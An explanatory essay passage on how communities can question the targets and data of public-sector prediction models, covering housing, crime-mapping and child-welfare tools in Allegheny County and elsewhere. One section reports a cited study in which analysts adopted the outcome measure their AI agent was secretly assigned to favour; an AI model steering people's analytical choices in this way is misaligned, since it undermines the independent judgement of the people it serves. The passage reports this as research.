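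Martin and colleagues apply the idea to the hospital model that predicted medical costs. Its designers assumed that sicker patients would spend more on care, whatever their background. The paper argues that the failure would probably have been avoided if African Americans with experience of the US health system had helped formulate the problem as equals. That is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight. Although groups have used system dynamics in public health and in work on food supply, the paper reports no trial with a predictive system. The method is also meant to teach communities to build system dynamics models themselves, which is likely to take far more than one session.

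### Choosing a threshold together

Wikipedia uses a model called ORES to score edits by how likely they are to be damaging. Somebody has to set the threshold, or cut-off score, and a threshold that catches more vandalism also gives volunteers more edits to check. In four workshops of two to three hours, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022, *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit*) asked 15 editors of English and Dutch Wikipedia to choose a threshold.

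Each editor first picked a threshold alone, using an interactive display, and wrote down their reasons. The group then compared everyone's choices in a table showing how each would affect newcomers, experienced editors and anonymous editors. After discussion, the group wrote general principles and then a joint proposal. They didn't have to agree, and could put forward up to three options with reasons for each. This rule would be useful in other consultations, because a forced consensus can hide a minority's objection.

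Some participants changed their minds. One Dutch editor, for example, dropped their first choice after hearing that administrators didn't want it. Another suggested replacing the single threshold with a traffic light that had an orange band for doubtful edits, an option the organisers hadn't offered. Among the 14 people who completed surveys, average self-rated understanding rose from 5.4 to 7.6 out of 10, and trust in the system rose from 6.5 to 7.4. The sample is too small to say much about either change.

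The higher trust may be misplaced. ORES learned from past edits that people had labelled, and the exercise gave participants no say in those labels. An agency could use the same format to win approval for a threshold on a model with a bad target. The workshop materials should also use ordinary words instead of statistical terms where possible. Even the paper at one point describes reducing false positives as catching all the damaging edits, when a false positive is a good edit that the model flags.

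### A map with adjustable settings

In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) let people in Milwaukee use a crime map like those police use. The map turns each recorded crime into a small hill and adds the hills together, so places with many nearby crimes stand out as hotspots. Participants could change the width and shape of the hills and how the map measured distance. They then placed five circles where they would send patrol cars, and answered interview questions. The participants were 39 community members, 14 people with technical backgrounds and seven police officers, and sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

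None of the officers changed the settings, although community members and technical participants often did. The researchers see this as anchoring, which means relying too much on the first information one gets. But one officer said the first map was good enough and the data behind it mattered more, which is reasonable. Seven officers are too few to show which explanation is more common.

Community members asked whether the police wanted the map to prevent crime or to find places to issue fines. They also questioned the data, pointing to police reports that bystanders' videos had contradicted. A technical participant described a loop in which more officers in an area write more tickets, which then seem to justify sending more officers. An officer added that some calls come from people who report someone as suspicious but can't say why.

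These are specific criticisms of the records, but the adjustable settings may not have prompted them, since the interviewers asked directly about the ethics and fairness of the data. Participants could change how the map drew crimes, but not the type of crime, the month or the source of the records. An organiser who offers adjustable settings should therefore also ask about the parts of the system that participants cannot adjust.

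The methods differ mainly in which choices they open up:

| Method | What participants can question | What they may miss | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comicboards, Kuo and colleagues | Purpose, target, features, testing and use | Decisions the organiser left off the boards | 21 people, 108 minutes each on average |
| Failure cards, Tang and colleagues | Causes of known harms and possible remedies | Failures nobody has reported | 22 people, eight sessions averaging 96 minutes |
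| System dynamics, Martin and colleagues | Causes of the problem, before anyone picks a target | Flaws in a finished model | No trial on a predictive system |
| Model card workshops, Shen and colleagues | The threshold and who bears its errors | The target and training labels | 15 people, four workshops of two to three hours |
| Adjustable map, Haque and colleagues | Settings, and purpose and data through interviews | Alternatives to recorded crime | 60 people, sessions of 60 to 90 minutes |

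Comicboards are the best starting point for an agency whose model already has a target, because they let people discuss the target directly without being told in advance that it is wrong. Failure cards suit a system that has been running long enough for people to have stories about it. An agency that hasn't chosen a target could begin with a causal diagram and hold the threshold workshop only after people have accepted the target.

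### A board for a school dropout model

Suppose a school district has mentors for 200 of its 1,500 new ninth-grade students and wants to offer them to the students who need them most. Its developers have trained a model to predict which students will drop out within three years. The district records a student as a dropout if the student leaves and no other school requests their file. The table gives the text for two boards, one about the target and one about the training data. The main character, Sam, has no stated gender.

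| Panel | Board on the target | Board on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sam is starting ninth grade. The district has mentors for 200 of the 1,500 new students. | The computer learns by looking at past students. |
| 2 | Staff want to find the students who most need a mentor. A computer will advise them. | It compares their ninth-grade records with what happened to them later. |
| 3 | The computer can't see who needs a mentor. It has to predict something that schools write down. | It uses what it has learned to give Sam a score. |
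| 4, blank | What could a school write down in the next three years that would show Sam had needed a mentor? | Which past students should the computer learn from? |
| 5, covered | The computer predicts whether Sam will leave within three years without another school asking for Sam's file. | The computer learns from students who started ninth grade here from 2016 to 2018. Some of them had mentors. |
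| Follow-up questions | Who would be counted but didn't need a mentor? Who needed one but wouldn't be counted? | Who is missing? What has changed since then? |

The facilitator shouldn't say "dropout" before uncovering the last panel of the target board, because most people will assume they know what it means. The facilitator shows comments from earlier participants between the blank panel and the last one, as in the housing study.

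Different people will probably notice different problems. An attendance clerk may know that when a family moves abroad, the new school rarely asks for the student's file, so the district counts the child as a dropout. A student may think of classmates who stopped doing schoolwork months ago but still come in every day for lunch, so the model counts them as successes. A mentor may point out that some past students stayed in school because of the help they got, so the model would learn that similar students don't need help.

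The note-taker should write down each comment in the participant's own words, along with the assumption it challenges and a way to check that assumption. To check the clerk's comment, staff could contact the families of 50 students chosen at random from the 300 recorded dropouts. If ten of the 50 had enrolled elsewhere, about 60 of the 300 records would be wrong, and the model might be directing mentors to students whose families are about to move.

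The eight boards in the housing study took 108 minutes, or 13.5 minutes each, so these two should fit into a 45-minute lesson with time for an introduction. It is worth trying them on two students first and asking each to explain what the computer predicts. If either says "who needs a mentor", the last panel of the target board needs rewriting.

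## Comparing models built on different outcomes and data

Comicboards can prompt someone to say that emergency room visits are a poor sign of harm, but they can't show who would get a home if the county predicted something else. To find out, developers have to build another model and compare how the two models rank people.

Suppose the invented county trains one model to predict four or more emergency room visits, and another to predict whether someone will use a homeless shelter in the next year. Both rank the same 1,000 applicants for 100 homes. If 65 people are in the top 100 on both lists, who gets the other 35 homes depends on which outcome the county chooses to predict. The organiser can ask participants about applicants who are in the top 100 on only one list, altering the profiles enough that nobody could recognise a real applicant.

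| Applicant | What the records show | Rank if the model predicts visits | Rank if the model predicts shelter use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | Two emergency room visits last year, no shelter stays | 84 | 390 |
| Lena | Eleven months in shelters, no emergency room visits | 350 | 47 |
| Gina | No visits, jail bookings or shelter stays | 930 | 910 |

Participants can say whether Hugo or Lena should come first without understanding AUC. Their reasons matter more than their votes, since one participant may think Lena is safe in a shelter while another remembers being robbed in one. The comparison also shows who would lose out from a change, because a home that goes to someone like Lena can't go to someone like Hugo. Gina ranks low on both lists, so participants won't discuss her unless the organiser adds her profile.

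### Building alternatives with experts in the room

Agencies rarely hold this kind of session, partly because building a second model takes so much work. *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software of the same name that lets a data scientist change the target or the population during a meeting and soon see a rough new model.

The data scientist starts by loading dated records, such as hospital visits and prescriptions, and defining each feature with a short query. For example, the paper's query `count {Diagnosis} from #now - 30 days to #now at every {Visit}` counts a patient's diagnoses in the 30 days before each visit. A doctor can read that line and object that 30 days is too short. The same query in SQL, the usual database language, takes several steps that most doctors couldn't check.

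A specification has four parts: when the model makes a prediction, which cases to leave out, which features to use and what to predict. To try another version, the data scientist copies the specification and edits one line, for example to predict a return to hospital within 90 days instead of 30. Tempo then trains a prototype and reports its AUC. It also raises an alert if the five most important features alone give at least 95% of the full model's performance, which can mean the model has learned something obvious.

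In the last step, the subgroup view, experts look for groups of people that a short rule can describe. In a demonstration using hospital records, patients with more than 20 past admissions were over three times as likely as average to return. Doctors already know that such patients are at risk, so an alert about them would add little. Users can also compare versions of a model, for example by searching for cases that one gets right and another gets wrong. An organiser could use a similar search to find people whose place on a waiting list would change.

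Sivaraman and colleagues tried Tempo with three teams. The first, a browser-extension start-up, wanted to predict whether someone would return to an open tab. The researchers used data from about 500 users to build one model for returns after at least five minutes and another for returns after at least an hour. Both had an AUC of around 0.7. A product manager thought the five-minute model picked up habits too brief to be useful, and suggested predicting returns between one and five hours later. The new model was about as accurate and closer to what the product needed.

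The second team worked on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its prototype used records of about 14,000 intensive care patients to predict who would need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in the next eight hours. An expert in medical data noticed that the patients with the most positive predictions had already received these drugs. The predictions were of little use to these patients' doctors, so the team excluded recent users and then anyone who had ever had the drugs. A clinician who saw the revised model doubted other rules it had learned, including one that relied on a history of gout.

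The third team wanted to predict which home health care patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its first model, trained on data from 7,537 patients, had an AUC of 0.585 and relied on conditions such as heart failure and cancer. A pharmacy expert called these predictors unsurprising and asked about causes that staff could prevent, such as patients not taking their medicines. The team then tried a model only for patients with kidney disease, but with just 1,849 patients its AUC fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. A clinical pharmacist pointed out that insurers often decide where patients go after hospital. The pharmacist suggested using predictions to argue with insurers instead, and the team drafted a new specification that compared home care with nursing facilities.

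The third team never found a workable model, but it learned this before spending long on one. All three cases show that people can criticise a target or a population when they see the results of a rough model built on it. The participants were data scientists and professionals, so it's unclear whether patients would find the method useful. The researchers also did most of the data preparation and early modelling themselves, and they didn't compare these teams with teams working in the usual way.

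An organiser who borrows the method should be careful when comparing AUC figures for models with different targets, because a higher AUC doesn't show that one target is better than the other. The browser team also tried predicting whether someone would return to a website, rather than to a particular tab, and the AUC rose to 0.83. Website visits were easier to predict, but that didn't make predicting them more useful.

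### Does quick testing improve people's choice of target?

People may favour the higher number anyway. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested this in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* with 48 students who had taken a machine-learning course or tutorial. Participants imagined working for a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task they had to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy, and in the other, students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring.

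Neither problem appeared directly in the data, so the participants had to choose a proxy from ten survey answers. For mental health, these ranged from frequent worry about mental health to frequent hand-washing. Participants could use one answer or combine two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. The software trained a model for each target and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of people with the recorded outcome whom it correctly identified.

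Each participant did both tasks, using a different one of four interfaces each time, so 24 people used each interface:

| Interface | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | They built a target, tested it and saw its sensitivity |
| Relevance first | A list with the targets closest in meaning to the goal at the top |
| Performance first | A list with the targets of highest sensitivity at the top |
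| Both | A list favouring targets that no other target beat on both relevance and sensitivity |

A language model calculated the relevance scores by comparing the wording of each target with that of the goal. Its scores agreed with those of four student raters about as closely as the raters' scores agreed with one another.

People who saw the performance list, or had no recommendations, chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant than those chosen by people who saw the relevance list. The difference in relevance was 1.33 standard deviations for the performance group and 1.14 for the group without recommendations. People without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and then drift towards ones with higher sensitivity.

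Guo and colleagues didn't tell participants how to balance relevance and performance, so a less relevant choice wasn't automatically a mistake. An imperfect proxy that a model can predict may help more people than an ideal one that it can't. But participants in every group described their choices as moderately relevant, and on average said they had given the two aims similar importance. Those who had made less relevant choices seem not to have noticed. One participant looked again at some high-scoring options and decided, "okay, there's a reason that this could be relevant".

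Quick testing helped people explore. Participants without recommendations looked at about 15 different targets in an average of 402 seconds, far more than a team could test by hand. Those who saw both scores looked at 8.5 targets and finished in 286 seconds on average, though chance could explain the difference in time.

The study's clearer finding is that people favour performance when it is the only thing with a number. It doesn't prove that speed itself distorts judgement, because all four interfaces gave quick results. The evidence is stronger for the performance list than for unaided trial and error. When the researchers recalculated relevance from participants' own judgements, the gap between having no recommendations and seeing both scores was 0.75 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) had found a similar bias in an earlier version of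 the study, in which 20 people compared the relevance and performance approaches.

The researchers also set up the tasks so that the most relevant answers were hard to predict, so the results show what people do when relevance and predictability conflict, but not how often they conflict in real projects. Experienced caseworkers might insist on a relevant target more firmly than the students did.

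In a consultation, participants could rate how well each possible target reflects the construct before seeing its AUC. The organiser would then show the ratings and AUCs together. A language model shouldn't supply these ratings, because "emergency room visits" sounds close to "serious harm to health" whether or not ill people go to emergency rooms. People who know which patients stay away from hospital can rate that target better than software that compares words.

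### Asking an AI model to write the alternatives

Data scientists increasingly ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write their modelling code. This makes alternative models easier to build, but the code may predict something other than what the agency needs. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic for one common mistake, ignoring the effect of past decisions on the recorded outcome.

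A worker at a child abuse hotline decides whether to investigate a call, and needs to know how likely the child is to be the subject of another call if the agency does nothing. Suppose that half of 100 similar families would have another call within six months without help. The agency investigates 80 of them, and the support they receive lowers their rate to 20%. The records then contain 16 further calls among those 80 families and 10 among the other 20, for a recorded rate of 26%. A second group of 100 families has a 30% risk without help, and the agency investigates none of them, so their recorded rate is 30%.

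A model trained on all these records would rank the second group as higher risk, so the worker would look at it first. That order is wrong, because without help the first group faces a 50% risk and the second a 30% risk. The first group looks safer only because the agency helped most of it.

One remedy is to train the model only on families the agency didn't investigate. Let Y(0) be the outcome without the intervention, Y the recorded outcome, X the features, and T=0 the people who didn't receive the intervention. Then:

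E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T=0]

The equation holds if, among people with the same features, the decision to intervene was unrelated to what would have happened without intervention, and some of those people received no intervention. If hotline workers based their decisions on something nobody recorded, such as how distressed a family sounded, the records gap returns.

Zhang and Coston asked models for code in three settings: child welfare, extra care for patients with complex needs, and job training. In each, the right target was the outcome people would have without the programme. They varied how much guidance the request contained and collected 9,240 responses, from six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. The table gives the share of responses whose code addressed the problem. In the last two columns, the request explained in ordinary language how the programme affects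 outcomes and when staff would use the predictions.

| Setting | Older models, no guidance | Newer models, no guidance | Older models, programme explained | Newer models, programme explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

With a full specification of the target, the assumption and the method, both sets of models were right at least 99% of the time. For the newer models, a few plain sentences about the programme that a caseworker could write were enough.

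Reading the explanation that comes with the code isn't a sufficient check. Without guidance, the newer models mentioned the problem but didn't fix it in 57% of the child welfare responses. Most of these responses warned that the predictions reflected past decisions, but an analyst in a hurry could miss the warning. Even when the request told the newer models to train only on people who hadn't received the programme, just 21% of the responses that followed this instruction stated any assumption behind the method.

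Analysts may also follow an AI agent's preferences. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly assigned each analyst's AI agent an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the expert analysts chose that measure. An organiser who receives three AI-written alternatives should therefore ask who picked the three targets and which past cases each model learned from.

The test has limits. The researchers judged the code without running it and used another language model for most of the scoring, though that model agreed with a human on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. They also didn't test whether the models would notice a bad proxy. In the health care setting, they counted code as correct if it predicted what a patient would cost without the extra care, although cost is the proxy that misled hospitals in the study of Black and white patients. Code could therefore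 pass by handling past decisions correctly, even if it predicted the wrong outcome.

### Allegheny County adds homelessness

Allegheny County faced the same problem with past decisions when it updated its housing score in August 2025. The county had used the score to assign homes for five years, so the recent records showed what happened to people after the score had helped some of them get homes. In its report on the update, the county's Department of Human Services describes the changes in enough detail to compare the two versions.

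The department expanded the training data from 9,213 assessments to 18,008, covering January 2016 to June 2024. It also added homelessness as a fourth outcome, alongside the original jail bookings, psychiatric stays and frequent emergency room visits. The department defines homelessness as any use of a shelter or contact with a street outreach team in the 12 months after the assessment. About 32% of people in the training data met this definition, making homelessness the most common of the four outcomes.

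To account for past housing decisions, the department trained the models only on people who hadn't received a home. That left too few people like those the county tends to house, so the department used propensity weighting, which makes some of the remaining people count more than others. Suppose ten applicants each had an 80% chance of getting a home, and eight of them got one. The two who didn't would each count as five people, so together they would represent all ten. If ten other applicants each had a 10% chance, nine would probably remain, and each would count as slightly more than one person.

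The department estimated these chances from 27,709 past assessments, about 13% of which had led to a home. It used the year, the applicant's scores, whether they were chronically homeless or in another priority group, and which caseworker handled the case. Including the caseworker accounts for some caseworkers being more successful than others at getting people housed, but it can't account for what a caseworker noticed about an applicant and never wrote down.

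Homelessness now makes up half the score, and each of the other outcomes makes up a sixth. The top risk band adds 15 points for homelessness and five for any other outcome. Someone in the top band for jail and emergency room visits, and the bottom band for everything else, has 10 points under both versions. Someone in the top band for homelessness alone had no points before and now has 15, so they would rank above the first person instead of below.

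They are also likely to be different kinds of people. The part of the model that predicts homelessness has an AUC of 0.71 for homelessness, but only 0.55 for frequent emergency room visits and for psychiatric stays, and 0.59 for jail. The county therefore learns little about who will go to hospital from predicting who will use a shelter. If all four outcomes measured the same underlying harm well, one would expect them to be more closely related.

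| Measure | Previous version | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for homelessness | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| AUC for psychiatric stays | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| AUC for four or more emergency room visits | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| AUC for jail bookings | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Precision for homelessness, scores 8 to 10 | 41% | 56% |
| Precision for four or more emergency room visits, scores 8 to 10 | 34% | 34% |
| Share of people scoring 8 to 10 who died | 4.5% | 4.4% |
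| Women among single people scoring 10 | 30% | 23% |
| Women among families scoring 7 to 10 | 83% | 71% |

The update identifies more people who go on to use shelters and predicts the original outcomes almost as well. The department also tested both versions on assessments from March to May 2025. Of the people who scored 10 under the new version, 19% had a recorded episode of homelessness within two weeks, compared with 15.2% of those who scored 10 under the old one. But as the department acknowledges, any score that gives half its weight to homelessness should predict homelessness better. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether homelessness should have that much weight.

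Deaths are a fairer test because neither version predicts them. The death rate hardly changed between versions, and the rate of fatal overdoses among people scoring 8 to 10 only went from 2.5% to 2.4%. On this evidence, the new score is about as good as the old one at finding people whose lives are in danger.

### Why homelessness, and who asked for it

The original developers had considered homelessness as an outcome and dropped it, partly because people at high risk of it were no more likely to die. The department brought it back, citing evidence that its two housing programmes "effectively eliminate the risk of future homelessness". A high score should therefore identify people whom a home would help.

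This is a better reason than predictive accuracy, because it concerns what a home can change. Someone at high risk of jail might go to jail even with a home. But the report doesn't name the studies behind the claim. A person with a home has little reason to use a shelter, so housing would reduce this outcome even if it did nothing for their health. The report also doesn't explain why homelessness should count for half the score instead of a quarter or a third. Shelter residents could have discussed this by looking at who would get a home under each weight.

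The report does not credit clients with the change. Under "Supporting stakeholders", it thanks 12 people for their work on the model or their expertise, and it doesn't mention focus groups or shelter residents. On its web page about the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services credits community feedback with data checks and the self-report questionnaire, but not with the new outcome. Clients may have influenced the decision in ways that neither document records. Some participants in the comicboarding study wanted the score to reflect dangers that hospital and jail records miss, and a few service providers contacted the county afterwards. But citing the new outcome as a result of consultation would require a document that connects the two.

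### What the comparison shows about women

A consultation should show people results like the change in women's share of top scores. Single people need a score of 10 to have the best chance of a home. If the county housed 100 single people chosen at random from those with that score, about 23 would be women under the update, compared with 30 before. The shares on the department's web page are slightly different, falling from 34% to 24%, perhaps because they cover everyone with a score of 10, not only single people.

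The department attributes the shift to a difference in risk, since 38% of men and 26% of women in its data were homeless within a year. It concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". This fits the shares by race, which moved by only a few points, but is harder to accept for women, whose share of top scores among single people fell by nearly a quarter.

Whether the shift is fair depends on whom the records count as homeless. A woman who sleeps on friends' sofas, or stays with a violent partner because she has nowhere else to go, is counted only if she uses a shelter or meets an outreach worker. If women are more likely than men to be in these situations, some of the gap between 38% and 26% comes from the definition. The report can't show whether this is the case, but refuge staff and women who have been homeless could say whether it is worth investigating.

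The department also doesn't report how many people would gain or lose a top score. Shares by race or sex can stay the same while most of the names on a list change. When the original tool replaced the old questionnaire, its developers estimated that 239 of 415 places would go to different people. Participants need the same kind of estimate for any update, along with profiles of some of the people it counts.

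Updating the housing score also changed the scores of people waiting for mental health residential programmes. The county scores them using two parts of the same model, those for psychiatric stays and emergency room visits. An organiser should ask early what else uses the model, because a session about housing would otherwise leave these applicants out.

### What every version can miss

Developers can only compare outcomes that somebody recorded. Allegheny County could build a version with equal weights, or one without jail bookings, but not one that predicts unreported assaults. Participants who choose between four recorded outcomes may settle on the best of them and never mention the harm that worries them most. The organiser should ask participants what outcomes are missing before showing any rankings, and again afterwards.

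Agreement between versions can also be misleading. In the invented county, both models rank Gina near the bottom, but this doesn't confirm that she is safe, because both depend on her turning up somewhere that keeps records. Ten models built from the same records could all rank her low for the same reason.

Some groups are missing from the data before anyone trains a model. Allegheny County learns about hospital stays and emergency room visits from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, so the department trained the hospital and emergency room parts of the model on the 13,673 assessments of people enrolled in Medicaid and left out the other 4,335. Subtracting the enrolled group from the full training group shows that Black people account for about 40% of the assessments left out, compared with 57% of those kept, although race is missing or listed as "other"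 for about a quarter of the ones left out. The department was reassured that the enrolled group and the full group had similar demographics, but enrolled people make up three-quarters of the full group, so this comparison hides much of the difference. Insurance may also affect how often people use hospitals, even among those of the same age and race. People who never asked the county for housing don't appear in any of the 18,008 assessments.

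In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed 11 officials from three Pennsylvania county health departments a prototype map. The map used the state's database of controlled prescriptions to estimate the risk of a fatal opioid overdose within six months. The model had an AUC of 0.861, and officials liked the idea of mapping risk. But they doubted that prescription records still matched the epidemic, since illegal drugs such as fentanyl now cause more of the deaths. "People aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago," one said. Another pointed out that people who see no doctor and get no prescriptions, and so aren't in the database, may be at greater risk.

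The researchers concluded that a model covering people who use illegal opioids, or one that predicts non-fatal overdoses, might serve officials better. This is mostly the researchers' interpretation. One official said it would be a "game-changer" to direct help to people after a non-fatal overdose, but the officials saw only one model and never chose between alternatives. The focus groups lasted just 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers recommend that future teams ask experts to compare several prediction tasks instead of commenting on one.

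If they had done so here, the comparison would have helped with only part of the problem. Developers could have retrained the model on newer prescriptions, or included stimulants, which the database already records. But ranking people who have no prescriptions would require other records, perhaps from ambulance crews or the police, and people who use drugs may have good reasons not to want the police involved.

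An organiser can at least show the gap by adding a blank profile to the session for someone with no records in any of the datasets. Participants can say who that person might be and who would know them. In the invented county, an outreach team could then visit 50 people sleeping outdoors and, with their consent, check how many appear in the data and where each version ranks them. If 20 of the 50 were missing altogether, the county could not have found this out by comparing its models.

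## What happens to an objection after it is made

Comparing two models can show that a critic was right about who would lose a home, but the agency still has to act on the finding. In Allegheny County, a resident's remark about hospital visits became a general sentence about incomplete data. Objections to the county's child welfare score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, are better documented. Call screeners, families and outside researchers have criticised the tool for years, and the county has published replies.

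### What the screening tool predicts

When somebody calls the county's hotline about a child, state law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other calls, a screener decides whether to send an investigator, and since August 2016 the tool has provided a score from 1 to 20. According to a review of research by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the score reflects the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, using 800 features.

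The score also sets a default. If it is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the default is to investigate. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

Removal of a child from the home is a proxy outcome for serious harm, and the county itself influences whether it happens. Figures in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) show that 13% of children in investigated referrals were placed outside the home within two years, compared with 5% of children whose referrals the county screened out. Screeners may have identified the children in most danger, but an investigation also gives the county a chance to find grounds for removal. The figures can't distinguish between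 these explanations.

The first version also predicted whether anyone would report the child again within two years, which happened to about half the children. The department dropped this target in December 2018 because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A parent with a hostile neighbour could have pointed this out, but the department doesn't say who raised the problem.

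### The call screeners' objection

Kawakami and colleagues watched call screeners at work and interviewed them for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The screeners saw a mismatch between their job, which was to judge whether a child was safe now, and what the model predicted, which was a court order up to two years away.

The longer view has a good defence. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe the tool's purpose as finding high-risk cases when the call itself reveals too little about a child's "immediate or long-arc risk". The caller can describe what is happening tonight, but a screener can't read years of records in a few minutes, so a score drawn from those records adds new information.

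This defence is weaker when the score sets the default. Suppose a teacher reports that a boy came to school without a coat, and old records give his family a score of 19. The screener thinks he is safe, but an investigator will visit his home because of a prediction about the next two years, unless a supervisor steps in. The county could measure how much the prediction period matters by training a version of the model on removal within 60 days and counting the families whose default would change.

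The department's 2024 review summarises the study by Kawakami and colleagues without mentioning the mismatch. The summary covers screeners' poor understanding of the score, the pressure some felt to follow it, and their sense that their feedback mattered little. The department could address all of these with better training and management, but answering the objection about the target might have required a new model.

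Staff who can't change a model can still object to its scores one case at a time. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they blamed the algorithm's reliance on historical data and its lack of context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. Disregarding a score may protect an individual family, but it doesn't change the model. An agency that recorded the reason for each disagreement could count how many were about historical data and send the total to the developers.

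### An outside audit of the design

The most detailed criticism of the tool's data is in *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool's second version by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU is a campaign group that questions whether the county should use such a tool at all, but the county could check the audit's calculations because it supplied the records and model weights used in them.

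When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation records, its AUC went from 0.739 to 0.737. The effect was the same when they left out indicators that someone in the household had ever been in jail, on probation or eligible for public benefits. Even when they removed both groups of records and the behavioural health data together, the AUC fell by less than 0.01. These records affect households unequally, since 27% of referrals involving Black households included someone with a probation history, compared with 9% of other referrals. The model predicts removal almost as well without such records, so the county has little reason to keep them for accuracy.

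The audit also examined how the tool combines scores. Each household is given the highest score of any child in it. If a call concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, but siblings aged 10 and 15 score 10 and 18, the household's score is 18 and the default is to investigate. Under this rule, 33% of Black households in the data were classified as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. The developers had generally reported accuracy for individual children, although screeners see one result per household.

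The training and test records came only from referrals the county had investigated, so they may be missing families whom screeners turned away. The second version also left out some public benefits data, but only because the data format had changed. Someone who saw a list of changes without the reasons might wrongly credit the tool's critics for that omission.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. The third version, in use by then, still drew on criminal justice and behavioural health records.

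### What families said, and the county's answer

For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. According to the county, participants felt that predictive tools widen surveillance, make agencies more punitive and repeat existing racism. They wanted the tools to ignore demographic data and ZIP codes, the money to go to families instead, and affected families to have more say.

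*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports a related criticism from research reviews and community workshops that these tools, by predicting maltreatment, focus on what is wrong with a family and ignore its strengths. This is an objection to what the tools predict. Training a model to predict removals does not train it to identify family support, such as a grandmother who could take the children in for a month.

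The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that the concerns Stapleton and colleagues reported "did not appear justified". It had evidence on racism that participants had not seen. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) compared decisions about Black and white children before and after the tool's launch. The racial gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had built the tool, though nobody commissioned the study.

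This finding and one mentioned in an earlier section, that the algorithm alone would have produced a wider racial gap than workers did, can both be true. They seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before and after they had the tool, while the other study compared the tool alone with screeners using it.

The study answers part of the complaint about racism but has no bearing on whether families should get the money or whether removal is a good measure of harm. The department lists the other complaints without giving a separate reason for rejecting them.

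The county's impact evaluation doesn't settle the question about the target either. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) set out to judge longer-term success by whether later referrals and removals fell. Yet the county had stopped predicting later referrals because they could reflect something other than serious harm. Injuries are a better check because they don't depend on the agency's decisions. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, the Black-white gap in children's hospital stays for injury narrowed by 56%, according to the department's review.

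Allegheny County was still using the tool in late October 2026. The Department of Human Services' web page about it, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The page doesn't mention any change in what the model predicts. If the model still predicts removal from the home, the county is presenting a prediction of removal as a prediction of harm, and parents who rely on the page won't know that there is a proxy to question.

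### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena argue that official records omit the objections that would constrain an agency most, a pattern they call the legibility trap. They borrow the idea from James Scott, who described how states simplify society into categories they can administer. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses the categories before anyone speaks. They think this is why the records include questions about data handling but omit demands not to deploy the screening tool. They say the records also omit the charge that the tool treats poverty as a danger to children.

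Pandey and Saxena each coded all 22 documents, noting how affected people appeared in them and marking an absence where an official text left out a claim that people had made elsewhere. They settled disagreements by discussion and do not report how often they agreed. Most disagreements were about whether a document had reworded people's input or left it out, and their argument depends most on that judgement.

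An absence counted under their own rule only if a community document, public testimony or advocacy record among the 22 contained the missing claim. Their eight Allegheny documents include none of these three types of source. Their evidence that families had challenged the link between poverty and risk comes from a 2019 study outside the collection. Five of the eight documents are older than that study. Two of the study's five authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, had helped build the tool, so the developers had heard the challenge and helped publish it, even if the county's documents omit it.

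The county's 2024 review, which the department lists online as *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, appears to be one of the eight. In it, the department records the view that such tools make agencies more punitive and that the money should go to families, then dismisses these objections in a few words. Pandey and Saxena's claim that challenges of this kind are absent from every official record is therefore too strong.

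The Detroit evidence is open to a similar doubt, because the city council may have understood the objection and disagreed with it. Tawana Petty, who had organised against police facial recognition, told the council that police were using it on Black residents while mostly white cities banned it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council treated a charge of racial surveillance as just one preference among others. Their source is a radio station's report of the vote, not the council's minutes, so members may have said more in reply.

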